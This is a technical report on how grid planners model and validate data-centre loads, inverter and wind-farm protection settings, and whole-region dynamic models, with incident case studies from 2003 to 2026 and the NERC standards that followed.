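Most data centres power their computers through uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs). When a battery UPS detects a voltage dip, it runs the computers from its battery, which lasts long enough to cover the fault or the time a backup generator takes to start. It switches the computers back to the grid once the voltage returns to normal, so the grid loses the load only briefly. Some sites instead use a flywheel that supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Staff typically have to reconnect these sites manually, so the load stays off the grid long after the fault has ended.

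Some owners also use controls that count dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, these controls move the site to backup power and keep it there until staff reconnect it. NERC (2025) called this approach "3 strikes you're out".

Utilities can cause repeated voltage dips. After a fault, automatic controls often switch the line back on in case the fault has cleared, as it usually has after a lightning strike. If the fault is permanent, each attempt causes another dip.

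### Six dips in 82 seconds

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the area served by Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that controls at the two ends of the line each tried three times to switch it back on, which led to six faults in 82 seconds. Protective relays correctly cleared each fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds. During the faults, voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

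About 1,500 megawatts of data centre load disconnected from the grid. Roughly 1,260 megawatts of it disconnected at the third dip, about 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it.

Utility equipment had not disconnected any of this load, and operators had not expected to lose it. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large generator, but not for losing this much load at once. NERC attributed most of the loss to the way the line's reclosing sequence interacted with the data centres' dip counters. It learned about the counters by talking to the owners. A recording of power and voltage at the substation would have shown when the load disconnected, but not why it did.

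Both sets of controls did what their owners intended. By NERC's times, no 60-second period contained more than four dips, so counters set to five would not have operated. The utility could also have waited longer between its attempts. But an engineer who studied a single fault would have had no reason to examine either setting.

### Larger losses since 2024

PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, reports another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in Dominion's area on February 17, 2025. A much larger loss followed on July 22, 2026. A mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and relays cleared it normally. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts then moved to backup power. This drop in load raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts to disconnect.

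The two figures add up to more than PJM's total of about 3,800 megawatts, perhaps because some load returned in between. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. PJM serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing load, so more than a third of that load may have left the grid because of one routine fault.

High voltage caused the second wave, so a model that included every data centre's low-voltage settings could have predicted the first wave and still missed the 1,099 megawatts that followed.

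Cryptocurrency mines behave in similar ways. NERC (2026) reviewed cases in which they reduced their load during faults that relays had cleared normally.

### Why the composite load model does not fit

The composite load model already has a component for electronic load, but it describes disconnection using only two voltage thresholds and a reconnection fraction. As voltage falls from the upper threshold to the lower one, the model disconnects a proportional share of the load. When voltage recovers, it reconnects a preset fraction immediately. An engineer cannot enter a delay, a rule triggered by the third dip in a minute, or a ten-minute wait before the site reconnects. NERC's draft warns that the results will be too optimistic and hide real risks.

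The composite model can also be too pessimistic. Recordings show that data centres that stay connected during a voltage dip draw nearly constant power, with modest variations caused by their controls, whereas the model's electronic load draws exactly constant power. In one planning study of future data-centre growth, this produced power swings that did not die away. The swings disappeared when engineers used a model with a slightly softer response.

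WECC (2025) nevertheless published interim values for the composite model, because its planners had no better model in their software. For an efficient site in a cool climate, it recommends treating 90 percent of the load as electronics and 10 percent as fans. The electronics start to disconnect when voltage falls to 85 percent of normal, and all of them have disconnected by about 50 percent. When voltage recovers, 85 percent of the disconnected load reconnects. To imitate a gradual return, planners can split the site into two or three blocks with different thresholds.

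These values give a very different result from the recorded one when applied to the 1,500 megawatts of data centres in the July 2024 event. If voltage falls below 50 percent, all 1,350 megawatts of electronics disconnect and 85 percent of them reconnect at once. About 200 megawatts stay disconnected, compared with 1,260 in the actual event. WECC also suggests testing reconnection of 70 and 100 percent, but even at 70 percent only about 400 megawatts would stay disconnected. The model allows reconnection to be set to zero, which would come much closer to the record, but the simulated load would still disconnect at the first dip instead of the third. WECC says its values are engineering estimates, not measurements from particular sites, and tells users to validate them.

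### A generic model with delays

The model that NERC's draft recommends for regional studies is PERC1, the "power electronic reconnecting and ceasing" model. It is a positive-sequence model, and it adds the missing delays:

1. If voltage stays below a threshold for a set time, a chosen fraction of the load leaves the grid.
2. Once voltage has stayed above a second threshold for another set time, some or all of that load starts to return.
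3. The returning load increases gradually over a chosen period.

NERC collected typical settings from UPS manufacturers and from Equinix, a data-centre operator. They vary widely.

| Source of settings | Load leaves below | After | Load may return above | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba | 80% of normal voltage | 1.5 seconds | 90% | 3 seconds (adjustable from 1 second to an hour) |
| Equinix | 90% | 0.1 seconds | 95% | 10 seconds (range 0 to 30) |
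| Vertiv | 70% | One cycle | 85% | 5 seconds (range 2.25 to 10) |
| Eaton, without special ride-through features | 70% | 0.001 seconds | 90% | 5 seconds (adjustable) |

None of these typical settings would reproduce the July 2024 event. NERC's plot of the voltage shows the faulted phase. If the other two phases stayed near normal, the positive-sequence voltage, roughly the average of the three, would have fallen only to 75 to 80 percent of normal, or (1 + 1 + 0.25)/3 to (1 + 1 + 0.40)/3. That is above the Vertiv and Eaton thresholds. It is low enough to start the Equinix timer and probably Toshiba's, but even the longest dip, at 66 milliseconds, was shorter than either delay. The simulated data centres would therefore have stayed connected through all six dips.

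If the voltage had fallen equally on all three phases, the model with the Vertiv and Eaton settings would have disconnected the load at the first dip and started reconnecting it after about five seconds. The real load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. PERC1's parameters, as the draft lists them, include neither a dip counter nor a high-voltage threshold, so even with better settings the model could not by itself reproduce the disconnection at the third dip or the second wave of July 2026.

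A data centre's electrical behaviour may also depend on how its staff run it. According to NERC's draft, many data centres run their UPSs in "eco-mode", in which grid power normally bypasses the converters to save energy. The same equipment can respond differently in this mode. Planners had a similar problem with steam plants whose governors were switched off.

If a planner does not know the settings, NERC's draft recommends simulating two extremes. In one, every data centre stays connected, which tests whether the grid can still supply them all after a failure. In the other, every data centre where the voltage dips far enough disconnects and does not reconnect. This is the most useful advice in the draft for the next few years, because it covers counters and other controls the planner does not know about. It does not cover sites that disconnect because of high voltage, unless the planner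 adds them. The second extreme may also be so severe that planners are tempted to ignore it, as many did with stalled air conditioners.

### Site-specific models and the measurements behind them

An owner or manufacturer can instead supply a model written for one site. An EMT model with the site's actual control logic could in principle include a dip counter. In *Large Load Modeling for Dynamic Studies*, a report for ESIG, Mitra (2026) says planners need such models when a site's controls or protection significantly affect the grid. But these models are complex and often proprietary, and planners often cannot get the facility data. Generic models are easier to inspect and run faster, so they suit regional studies. ERCOT (2026) told an ESIG workshop in June that no standard model of large computing loads existed.

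Engineers have validated these models much less than they have validated generator models. WECC's interim values come from specifications and industry practice. For PERC1, NERC's draft relies mainly on the suppliers' settings. Its worked examples run the model in two simulation programs with invented voltage dips, which tests whether the programs agree. The draft also reproduces fault recordings from real sites. Some show nearly constant power during a dip, and one shows the power of a data centre with a dip counter falling to zero within about 50 milliseconds. These recordings are good evidence for the general types of behaviour, but they do not show how many sites have counters or how their owners have set them.

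The draft describes one direct comparison of an EMT model with hardware. Engineers applied a voltage dip to a commercial power supply for cryptocurrency mining and compared its response with that of the model, which ERCOT has since made public. The comparison supports the model of the power supply, but it does not cover the UPS, the cooling or the site-wide controls, which caused most of the loss in July 2024.

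More recordings would help, provided they cover the right behaviour. Mitra recommends field measurements, staged tests or recordings of disturbances, but NERC's draft calls controlled tests of a whole data centre impractical. Fault recorders capture the voltage and current waves in detail, but usually for only a second or two, so one recording would miss most of an 82-second sequence. PMUs record continuously but smooth out fast changes. In NERC's example, a PMU reduced a 20-hertz oscillation to about a fifth of its true size. This matters at sites that train AI models, because training can make power demand rise and fall rapidly. NERC's draft therefore recommends continuously recording the waves themselves at selected sites, although this requires a lot of storage.

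### What the new rules require

Until 2026, NERC's mandatory standards did not apply to data centres as such. In May, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), listing essential actions for the companies already under its authority. On July 16, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to write binding standards, saying that voluntary timelines did not provide enough certainty. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) set deadlines of December 31, 2026 for the initial standards and March 1, 2027 for a plan for the next ones.

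The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards still need FERC's approval.

The version that passed the ballot applies to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In April, NERC had proposed thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. The higher thresholds exclude a 30-megawatt data centre, although MOD-026-2 can require a checked model for a solar plant of that size.

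Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation by an ERCOT engineer, describes the duties in the August drafts:

- **Models.** Under CLO-001, owners provide data on tripping, ride-through and recovery, and on how they expect to use the computers. They update the data at least every 13 months, as well as after commissioning and after any change that the planning coordinator has defined as significant.
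- **Verification.** Owners document that the site-specific parameters match the design and settings of the installed equipment.
- **Recordings.** Under CLO-003, whoever owns the main transformer records faults and longer disturbances on all three phases. The data-centre owner records when its circuit breakers operate.

These duties include verification but not validation. Under MOD-026-2, a generator owner must compare its model with a measured response, but a data-centre owner would only have to show that the model's settings are right. A data-centre owner could therefore document every PERC1 parameter correctly and still submit a model that leaves out the data centre's dip counter. The new recorders should eventually supply the evidence for validation. Meier says the NERC working group on large loads plans to propose a standard on validation, model quality and event reporting, but he describes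 its start as uncertain.

The first standards also set no minimum ride-through performance, which PJM expects NERC to address in 2027. Without waiting for NERC, PJM (2026) asked FERC on November 16 to approve voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for computing loads of 50 megawatts or more, starting on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before they connect, and existing ones would generally have a year.

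PJM says these requirements would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event. They would also make some existing evidence out of date, because owners who change their settings to comply will need new models, and planners will need recordings of how the changed sites behave.

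## Finding the protection and control settings that models leave out

Like the data centres with dip counters, generators and transmission lines can have settings that planners do not know about. A protection setting is a threshold and delay that determine when equipment disconnects or limits itself. Such settings have turned ordinary faults into some of the largest losses of power since 2003.

### Why a setting can stay hidden

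A protection setting has no effect until a disturbance crosses its threshold. Suppose a solar plant has ridden through twenty voltage dips, the deepest to 70 percent of normal for a tenth of a second. The recordings rule out any setting that would have tripped the plant in one of those dips, but they are equally consistent with a trip at 65 percent, at 40 percent or never. A counter that trips the plant after several dips close together is even harder to detect, because twenty dips on twenty different days never take the count above one. Staged tests are usually too mild to reveal much more about these settings.

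The settings are also scattered. A solar plant has some in the firmware of each inverter, some in the plant controller and others in the relays on its cables and main transformer. The manufacturer may have chosen some and a contractor others, and the owner may have no complete list. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* attributes part of the problem to the division of labour between plant engineers and grid engineers. This suited older plants, because heavy rotating machines respond to disturbances in predictable ways, but manufacturers designed inverters without adequate specifications of what the grid needed from them.

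An engineer can find a setting that has the wrong value in the model by comparing the model with the plant. A setting that is missing from the model is harder to find, because checking the model's numbers will not reveal it. Somebody has to ask what else the equipment can do. Some settings cannot be represented in the model at all. For example, a positive-sequence model cannot simulate a trip caused by a distorted wave, even if the engineer knows the exact threshold. The engineer then needs an EMT model, or the owner has to change the plant so that a distorted wave no longer trips it.

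### Line relays in the August 2003 blackout

The blackout of August 14, 2003 affected 61,800 megawatts of load, according to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). It began in northeastern Ohio, where several lines sagged into trees. At 16:05:57 a relay opened the 345-kilovolt Sammis-Star line, although the line had no fault. NERC's analysis, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, treats this trip as the turning point, after which the cascade was "difficult or impossible to stop with installed protection and controls".

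The relay was a distance relay, which divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current to find the impedance:

Z = V / I

A short circuit lowers voltage and raises current, so a low impedance normally indicates a fault, and the impedance value indicates how far away the fault is. Many distance relays also cover a zone beyond the far end of their own line, as a backup in case another relay fails. Faults in this zone are farther away, so the relay trips at a higher impedance for them than for faults on its own line.

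A heavy load at low voltage can produce the same reading. At 85 percent of normal voltage and 150 percent of rated current, the impedance is 0.85/1.5, or 57 percent of its value at full load. On Sammis-Star, low voltage and a current above the line's emergency rating brought the impedance inside the backup zone. Similar relays then opened other overloaded lines in Ohio and Michigan.

Planners had generally assumed that an overloaded line would stay in service while operators found a way to relieve it. The exciter relays at McNary in 1996 had malfunctioned, but the Sammis-Star relay worked as its engineers had set it. The models that planners used left out this setting, although it was in the utility's files and a positive-sequence model could have represented it, since the calculation needs only voltage and current.

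NERC later required owners to set such relays so that they do not trip at 150 percent of the line's rating and 85 percent of normal voltage. This remedy works without better models because it moves the threshold beyond what an ordinary overload can reach. Planners can therefore leave the relay out of many studies without being misled.

### Wind farms that counted faults

On September 28, 2016, two tornadoes struck transmission lines about 170 kilometres apart in South Australia, causing five faults and six voltage dips in about a minute and a half. Relays cleared every fault on time, and the region's wind turbines could ride through any one of the dips. But nine wind farms lost a combined 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds, according to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), a report by AEMO, Australia's electricity market operator.

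At eight of the nine wind farms, the turbines had a limit on how many voltage dips they would ride through within a set period. The limit protects the drive train from repeated mechanical stress and gives resistors time to cool after they absorb surplus energy during a dip. The limits differed between wind farms.

| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Times turbines entered ride-through | Result | Output lost (MW) |
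|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | Most turbines disconnected or cut their output after the third dip | 198 |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | Turbines stopped after the sixth dip | 194 |
| Mt Millar | No preset limit | 5 | Power fell to zero during each dip and recovered slowly | 65 |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | Stayed in service | 26, briefly |

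The operators had prepared for the sudden loss of about 260 megawatts, the output of the largest group of wind farms that a single failure could disconnect. South Australia lost about 200 megawatts during the third dip and the next few seconds, and about 260 during the sixth. Either loss was roughly within what the operators had planned for, but the two came seven seconds apart. Imports from neighbouring Victoria rose to replace the missing power until a protection scheme opened the connecting lines, cutting off another 900 megawatts. Frequency then fell too fast for the relays that disconnect blocks of customers to act, and all 850,000 customers lost power.

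AEMO had not known the limits existed. None of the affected wind farms' models included them, so a planner could have simulated any number of faults without seeing a turbine disconnect. AEMO's studies of new plants focused on the faults that pulled voltage lowest and lasted longest, because these had historically caused the most trouble. AEMO also did not usually test ride-through on site, because that requires deliberately causing a fault on the network. Instead it compared models with recordings of natural faults, and no one had reported a problem with repeated faults. Some European countries test single turbines with simulated voltage dips, but AEMO understood that nobody had used those tests to simulate several faults in quick succession.

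To predict the result, a planner who knew the limits would also have needed to know the voltage at which each turbine starts ride-through, because a turbine counts a dip only if the voltage at its terminals falls that far. This threshold varied from 80 to 90 percent of normal. A few turbines with a limit of two dips stayed connected because only two of the six dips were deep enough at their terminals to count.

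AGL, which owned some of the wind farms, replied that they had performed in accordance with their design, licences and the performance standards. That seems right, because the standards set no specific minimum that would have prevented the loss. Even if a plant complies with every rule, its model can still misrepresent its behaviour.

The owners soon raised the limits, some from two dips to six and others from five to twenty. On March 3, 2017, three severe faults struck within two seconds, and the wind farms that had dropped out first in September stayed connected. AEMO thought some or all of their turbines would probably have disconnected under the old settings. But six months after the blackout, it did not know how three other wind farms would respond to repeated faults. Two operators had not answered, and the third said it could not provide the information.

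### Solar plants in California and Texas

Six weeks before the South Australian blackout, the Blue Cut wildfire burned under a group of major transmission lines northeast of Los Angeles. At 11:45 on August 16, 2016, a fault on one of the lines lasted two and a half cycles, about 40 milliseconds, and solar plants across a wide area cut their output by 1,178 megawatts, even though the fault had not disconnected any of the plants from the grid.

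NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 megawatts of the loss to inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency. The fault distorted the voltage wave, so the inverters computed a frequency below 57 hertz, low enough to trip them within 10 milliseconds. The actual frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.

A small distortion can cause this error. One cycle lasts 16.67 milliseconds at 60 hertz and 17.54 at 57 hertz. If an inverter timed a single cycle, and the fault delayed the end of that cycle by 0.9 milliseconds, the inverter would measure 57 hertz. The delay is equivalent to a jump of about 19 degrees in the voltage angle. In a positive-sequence model, nothing would cause the simulated inverter to trip.

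About another 450 megawatts came from momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while voltage is outside its normal range. Most inverters then in service did this when voltage fell below 90 percent of normal, and some took about two minutes to return to full output. This behaviour is much easier to include in a positive-sequence model, if the modeller knows about it.

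Confusion over a NERC standard caused part of the trouble. The standard defines a "no-trip zone", a range of voltage and frequency in which plants must stay connected. Grid engineers assumed that a connected plant would keep supplying current, while some manufacturers and owners thought the standard permitted momentary cessation. Many manufacturers also believed the standard required their inverters to trip immediately below 57 hertz, when it only allowed them to do so.

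Once Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator knew what to look for, they counted eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. NERC warned that there could be others, because control-room telemetry arrived only every few seconds and could miss a plant that stopped and recovered quickly.

Manufacturers responded to the frequency error by adding a delay before the trip, but faults continued to expose other settings. On May 9, 2021, a fault at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, Texas, led solar plants to cut their output by about 1,100 megawatts. On June 4, 2022, a fault in the same area reduced solar output by 1,711 megawatts. Losses at gas-fired plants brought the total to 2,555 megawatts, close to the sudden loss of 2,750 megawatts that Texas planned for.

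NERC and Texas RE investigated both events together. In 2021 the largest single cause was loss-of-synchronism protection, which trips an inverter if the angle of the grid's voltage suddenly moves too far from the angle the inverter is tracking. In 2022 the main causes were overcurrent trips and a different function that reacts to jumps in angle. Planners had no warning of either event from the plants' models. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) reports that planning studies had not predicted any of the major losses since 2016, and that NERC could not reproduce them in simulation afterwards.

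### What the owners' records contain

To find out how common such settings were, NERC sent an alert in March 2023 that required owners of solar plants to report their protection settings. Four days before the deadline, it had received 15 worksheets. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Report* (2023) explains that so few had arrived because many owners had not kept the information and turned to consultants, who could not get it from the owners or the manufacturers. The manufacturers had often lost track of a plant once it was running, and had no record of settings that the owner could change. After an extension, nearly all the owners replied, but many had misunderstood the questions. One owner of about 4,000 megawatts of capacity reported that its inverter manufacturers had seen no inadvertent tripping elsewhere, although the same equipment had been involved in major disturbances.

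About 45 percent of the solar fleet had loss-of-synchronism protection switched on, and roughly half of those had a threshold below the 30 degrees that NERC recommends. Positive-sequence models do not include this protection, and older EMT models generally leave it out too, so even a planner who ran an EMT study could have missed it.

The survey also showed how a plant could comply with the no-trip zone and still trip inside it. The zone applies where the plant connects to the grid, but many owners had set their inverters to trip exactly at the edge of the zone. The transformer and cables between an inverter and the connection point often make voltage more extreme at the inverter, so it can trip while voltage at the connection point is still within the zone.

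NERC issued a second alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, in June 2024, and this time also asked for data on the models. In its findings, published in April 2025, NERC (2025) counted ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants had unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. About 10,000 megawatts of that came between 2020 and 2024.

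NERC compared the field settings that the owners of 150 plants reported with the values in the owners' model files and in the region-wide model. The table shows how often they matched.

| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Owner's model file and region-wide model | Field and region-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Droop when frequency is high | 40% | 45% | 30% |
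| Droop when frequency is low | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Deadband below 60 hertz | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| Deadband above 60 hertz | 40% | 70% | 33% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through begins | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through begins | 52% | 66% | 37% |

The worst result is for the voltage at which low-voltage ride-through begins. The field entry matched the region-wide model in only 27 percent of cases. This setting determines when an inverter leaves normal operation and changes the current it supplies. If the setting is 90 percent in the model and 80 percent at the plant, a dip to 85 percent will change the simulated plant's behaviour but not the real one's.

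For that setting, the value owners entered for their model matched their model file in 93 percent of cases. Most owners therefore reported their model's contents correctly, but the model did not agree with what they said was in the plant. Agreement fell further between the owner's file and the region-wide model, which matched in 69 percent of cases. A planner who corrected only one of these steps would still have many wrong values. For droop at low frequency, however, the region-wide model matched the field slightly more often than the owner's file did.

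These percentages compare the models with the "field" values that owners entered in a worksheet. NERC didn't inspect the inverters or measure how the plants behaved. Since owners had misunderstood earlier questions, some mismatches are probably worksheet mistakes, and the model may be right. Some may also arise because a generic model has one threshold where the real plant has several. NERC's tables don't show the size of the differences either, so a gap of one percentage point may count the same as a gap of twenty. Even a perfect match would not reveal a dip counter, which would not appear anywhere in the table.

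The findings are still strong evidence that the process for passing settings from plant to planner does not work. If two records of the same number differ, at least one is wrong, and planners cannot tell which without going back to the plant. Planners also often have just one model. According to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date*, only 7 percent of owners submit both a standard model and the manufacturer's own, though a 2023 FERC order says they should submit both.

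### The essential actions of May 2025

On May 20, 2025, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the strongest kind it has. NERC set out four essential actions:

1. Transmission owners and planners should publish specific requirements for how inverter-based plants behave during and after a disturbance, including delays or filtering to prevent false trips.
2. Planners should ask for reports that compare the models with measurements of the actual inverter, and for a document that links each model parameter to a setting in the equipment.
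3. They should review the plants already operating, compare recorded behaviour with the models, and correct whichever is at fault.
4. Plant owners should keep a current list of settings, check that the installed plant matches the one planners studied, and make sure that firmware updates do not reset parameters to factory defaults.

The second action would catch many of the mismatches that NERC found, because somebody has to look up the real setting for each number in the model. It might not have caught the South Australian limits. If the document is built from the model's parameters, it has no entry for a function that the model lacks. To find such a function, an engineer would need to go through the equipment's full list of functions and check where each one appears in the model. The fourth action would help somewhat, because owners would keep descriptions of their plants' controls. A planner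 who read that a turbine counts voltage dips could then ask for the limit.

Companies had to answer NERC's questions by August 18, 2025, but they faced no penalty for not carrying out the actions. Planners could answer "No Plans to Update". NERC said it would give FERC an anonymised report on the responses, but it does not appear to have published one. In February 2026, Texas RE was still planning to follow up with planners and owners in its area, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026). It is therefore unclear how much effect the alert has had.

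According to the same minutes, every loss in Texas in 2025 from inverter-based plants failing to ride through a fault was below 500 megawatts, far less than at Odessa. Corrected settings may explain this, but one year without a large loss is weak evidence, because the size of a loss also depends on where faults happen and how much the plants are producing at the time. Some of the causes were still familiar nine years after the Blue Cut fire. Plant controllers had measured frequency wrongly during faults and kept turbines and inverters from operating properly.

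### Proprietary code, cost and missing data

The most faithful model of an inverter contains the manufacturer's own control code. Manufacturers usually protect this code by supplying it as a compiled program, which a planner can run but not read. The planner can look for hidden thresholds by simulating deeper, longer and repeated voltage dips, which is far safer than testing them on a real plant. But this search finds only what the chosen tests trigger, and it cannot find functions that the manufacturer left out of the model.

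Planners still need simpler models for regional studies, and each simplification can remove a setting. In *IBR Modeling Update*, Quint recommends comparing the EMT model with the manufacturer's positive-sequence model, then comparing that model with the standard one, and requiring an explanation for any difference.

The plant's owner bears most of the cost. Someone has to visit the plant, read out the settings and perhaps pay the manufacturer, whose support depends on a service agreement that the owner may not have. Most of the benefit goes to everyone else on the grid, so it is unsurprising that NERC found many owners doing only what the rules required. The duties in MOD-026-2 should change this from 2029. For new plants, the Level 3 alert suggests the cheaper option of writing lifelong model support into the purchase contract, while the buyer still has some leverage.

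Neither course helps much if the manufacturer has gone out of business. For such plants, NERC recommends validating a standard model against the plant's recorded performance. That can correct the model's response to ordinary disturbances, but the untested thresholds remain unknown.

It can be easier to change a setting than to model it. After the Sammis-Star trip, the South Australian blackout and the Blue Cut fire, engineers raised limits or added delays so that similar disturbances would no longer trip the equipment. There seems to be room to do more of this, since NERC found that about two-thirds of the protection settings that owners reported did not use the inverters' full capability. Some of that margin may be needed to protect equipment or staff, but the rest makes plants trip earlier than they have to.

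If owners set the protection as wide as the hardware allows, fewer faults will reach its limits, but planners still need to know those limits. Some older inverters cannot be changed this way. For those, NERC advises telling grid operators which conditions will make the plants trip, so that the operators can include the lost generation in their studies.

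## Comparing a whole region's model with a recorded event

Even if every owner documented every setting correctly, a model of the whole grid could still behave wrongly. Engineers check for this by simulating a recorded disturbance across a region, as Bonneville's engineers did for August 1996, and comparing the results with recordings from many places. Singh (2025), chair of the team that revised NERC's rules on such comparisons, writes in the slides *System Model Validation with IBRs* that the comparisons rest on the premise that owners have already verified and validated each component's model. This premise often fails in practice, so regional comparisons also turn up plants whose models are wrong or missing.

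### Why good component models can make a bad system model

Small errors in the models of individual units add up across a region if they are in the same direction. Suppose a model overstates a 500-megawatt unit's response to a frequency dip by 2 megawatts, an error too small for some plant recorders to show. If 200 units have unrelated errors of this size, the errors mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 2 × √200, or 28 megawatts. If all 200 models share the same bias, the simulated grid has 400 megawatts of support that the real grid lacks. Shared biases are likely because many models use the same equations and default values.

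Controls can also interact. At John Day and The Dalles, two dams on the Columbia River, neighbouring generators regulate voltage at the same point, and a control called cross-current compensation keeps them from working against each other. WECC's *Model Validation Report for May 16, 2014 RAS Event* (2014) explains that the region's simulation program had no model of this control. The omission caused no problems in planning cases, which often give identical units identical outputs. When engineers entered the outputs from a real evening, the simulated generators became unstable.

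The starting conditions may be wrong too. On the day of a disturbance, lines may be out for repair and different plants may be running than in the base case, so the same failure can have a different outcome.

### How planners assemble a base case

The standard MOD-032-1 currently governs how planners collect the data. NERC's *Data for Power System Modeling and Analysis* (2025), a draft of the standard's replacement, MOD-032-2, keeps the same basic process. Owners of generators and lines, among others, submit data at least every 13 months, in the format their planners specify. If a planner raises a technical concern, the owner has 90 days to correct the data or justify it. The coordinator then passes the models for its area to NERC or a designated organisation, such as WECC in the West, which combines them into a case for the whole interconnection.

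FERC's estimates imply about 2,800 registered data suppliers, though a company that registers in several roles counts more than once. An owner whose data have not changed since the last submission need only confirm this in writing. A wrong value can therefore stay in the base case for years if nobody changes the equipment or questions it.

MOD-032-2 takes effect on April 1, 2028, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies. Owners then have another year before they must submit data under the new rules. The draft adds data on rooftop solar and other small generators on local networks, and allows estimates where companies cannot obtain the real figures. It also requires owners to supply the dynamic model that the planner accepted under MOD-026, where one exists. This should reduce the mismatches that NERC found between inverter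 plants' own model files and the region-wide model.

### From recording to comparison

MOD-033-3, which took effect on April 1, 2026, requires planning coordinators to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs* (2025) explains the standard and describes the work in roughly this order:

1. **Choose an event.** The loss of a large generator moves frequency everywhere, so it suits a test of the whole interconnection. Switching a line may test only one area.
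2. **Rebuild the conditions just before it.** Engineers adjust the base case to match the real line outages, generator outputs, voltage settings, loads, transformer taps and capacitor banks.
3. **Run the model undisturbed.** Frequency and voltages should stay flat. If they move, the data contain an error, and later results mean little.
4. **Enter the switching sequence.** Engineers use relay records, fault recorders and operators' logs to list every trip and switching action with its time.
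5. **Simulate and compare.** They plot the simulated frequency, voltages, line flows and plant outputs against the recordings.
6. **Trace the discrepancies.** They work out which equipment could have caused each mismatch and contact whoever owns the data.

Rebuilding the conditions before the event has historically taken the most time. NERC's 2010 task force reported that engineers needed nearly a year to build the power flow for August 1996. Building the case for the August 2003 blackout took thousands of hours, and the task force still called its validity questionable. The work is hard partly because control rooms and planners use different models. A control-room model usually represents every circuit breaker, whereas a planning model merges the equipment in a substation into a few connection points, often under different names. Neighbouring control centres may also sample their meters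 at different moments, so their figures for the same line can differ.

The task force gave an example of how to trace a discrepancy. A large generator trips in the south, and the recordings show more power flowing from the north than the simulation does. The northern governors may be responding more strongly than their models, so engineers check recordings from individual northern plants, for instance by playback. If the owner needs time to correct a model, the coordinator can use an interim version fitted to the recording.

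### Palo Verde in June 2004

A regional comparison can expose an error in a plant model that has already passed its own tests, as it did at Palo Verde. According to WECC's *Results of 6-14-04 Westwing/Palo Verde Disturbance Validation Study* (2005), the simulation of the 40-second fault roughly matched the dip in frequency to 59.55 hertz but did not reproduce the voltage collapse near the plant. The simulated generators' reactive power peaked at about 1,500 megavars, 25 percent more than the 1,200 the real generators reached. NERC's task force later gave an excess about twice as large, perhaps because it compared a different moment.

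Engineers had verified the generator model in tests with voltage up to 8 percent above the generator's rated value. During the fault, the field current reached about 1.4 times its full-load value, a condition they could not create in a test. At that level, the iron core saturated far more than the model predicted. WECC's engineers raised the model's saturation constant until the simulated reactive power matched the recording.

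They also corrected the model of the limiter that cuts the field current. The limiter had acted 20 seconds into the fault, and a recording of its behaviour was available. With both changes, the simulated reactive power agreed closely with the recordings, and the voltage matched reasonably well.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked whether the units would have tripped under other conditions. In the corrected model, they stayed connected if the fault lasted only 19 seconds, ending just before the limiter acted. They still tripped if three lines that had failed early in the event stayed in service. One protective device at one plant therefore seems to have determined the outcome, though the engineers had fitted the model to this same event.

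### Two studies of a generation loss in 2014

On May 16, 2014, a 500-kilovolt line in Oregon tripped while the parallel line was out for construction. An automatic protection scheme, called a remedial action scheme (RAS), disconnected 2,563 megawatts of generation, and frequency fell to 59.72 hertz. A new link between most of the control-room model and the planning case helped WECC finish its study of the event in less than three months.

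The simulated frequency matched the recordings quite well, but power flows on major paths and the responses of individual generators matched less closely. Frequency is easier to match because it reflects the grid's total response, so a plant that responds too strongly in the model can offset one that responds too weakly.

The study also found that many wind generators had no dynamic model, so engineers had to treat several hundred megawatts of generation as negative load. There was also no model of a protection scheme at the Kemano plant in British Columbia, which disconnected a 110-megawatt unit when the disturbance made power surge. The engineers entered this trip by hand. A planner who simulated the Oregon failure in advance would have missed the trip, because nothing in the model could have caused it.

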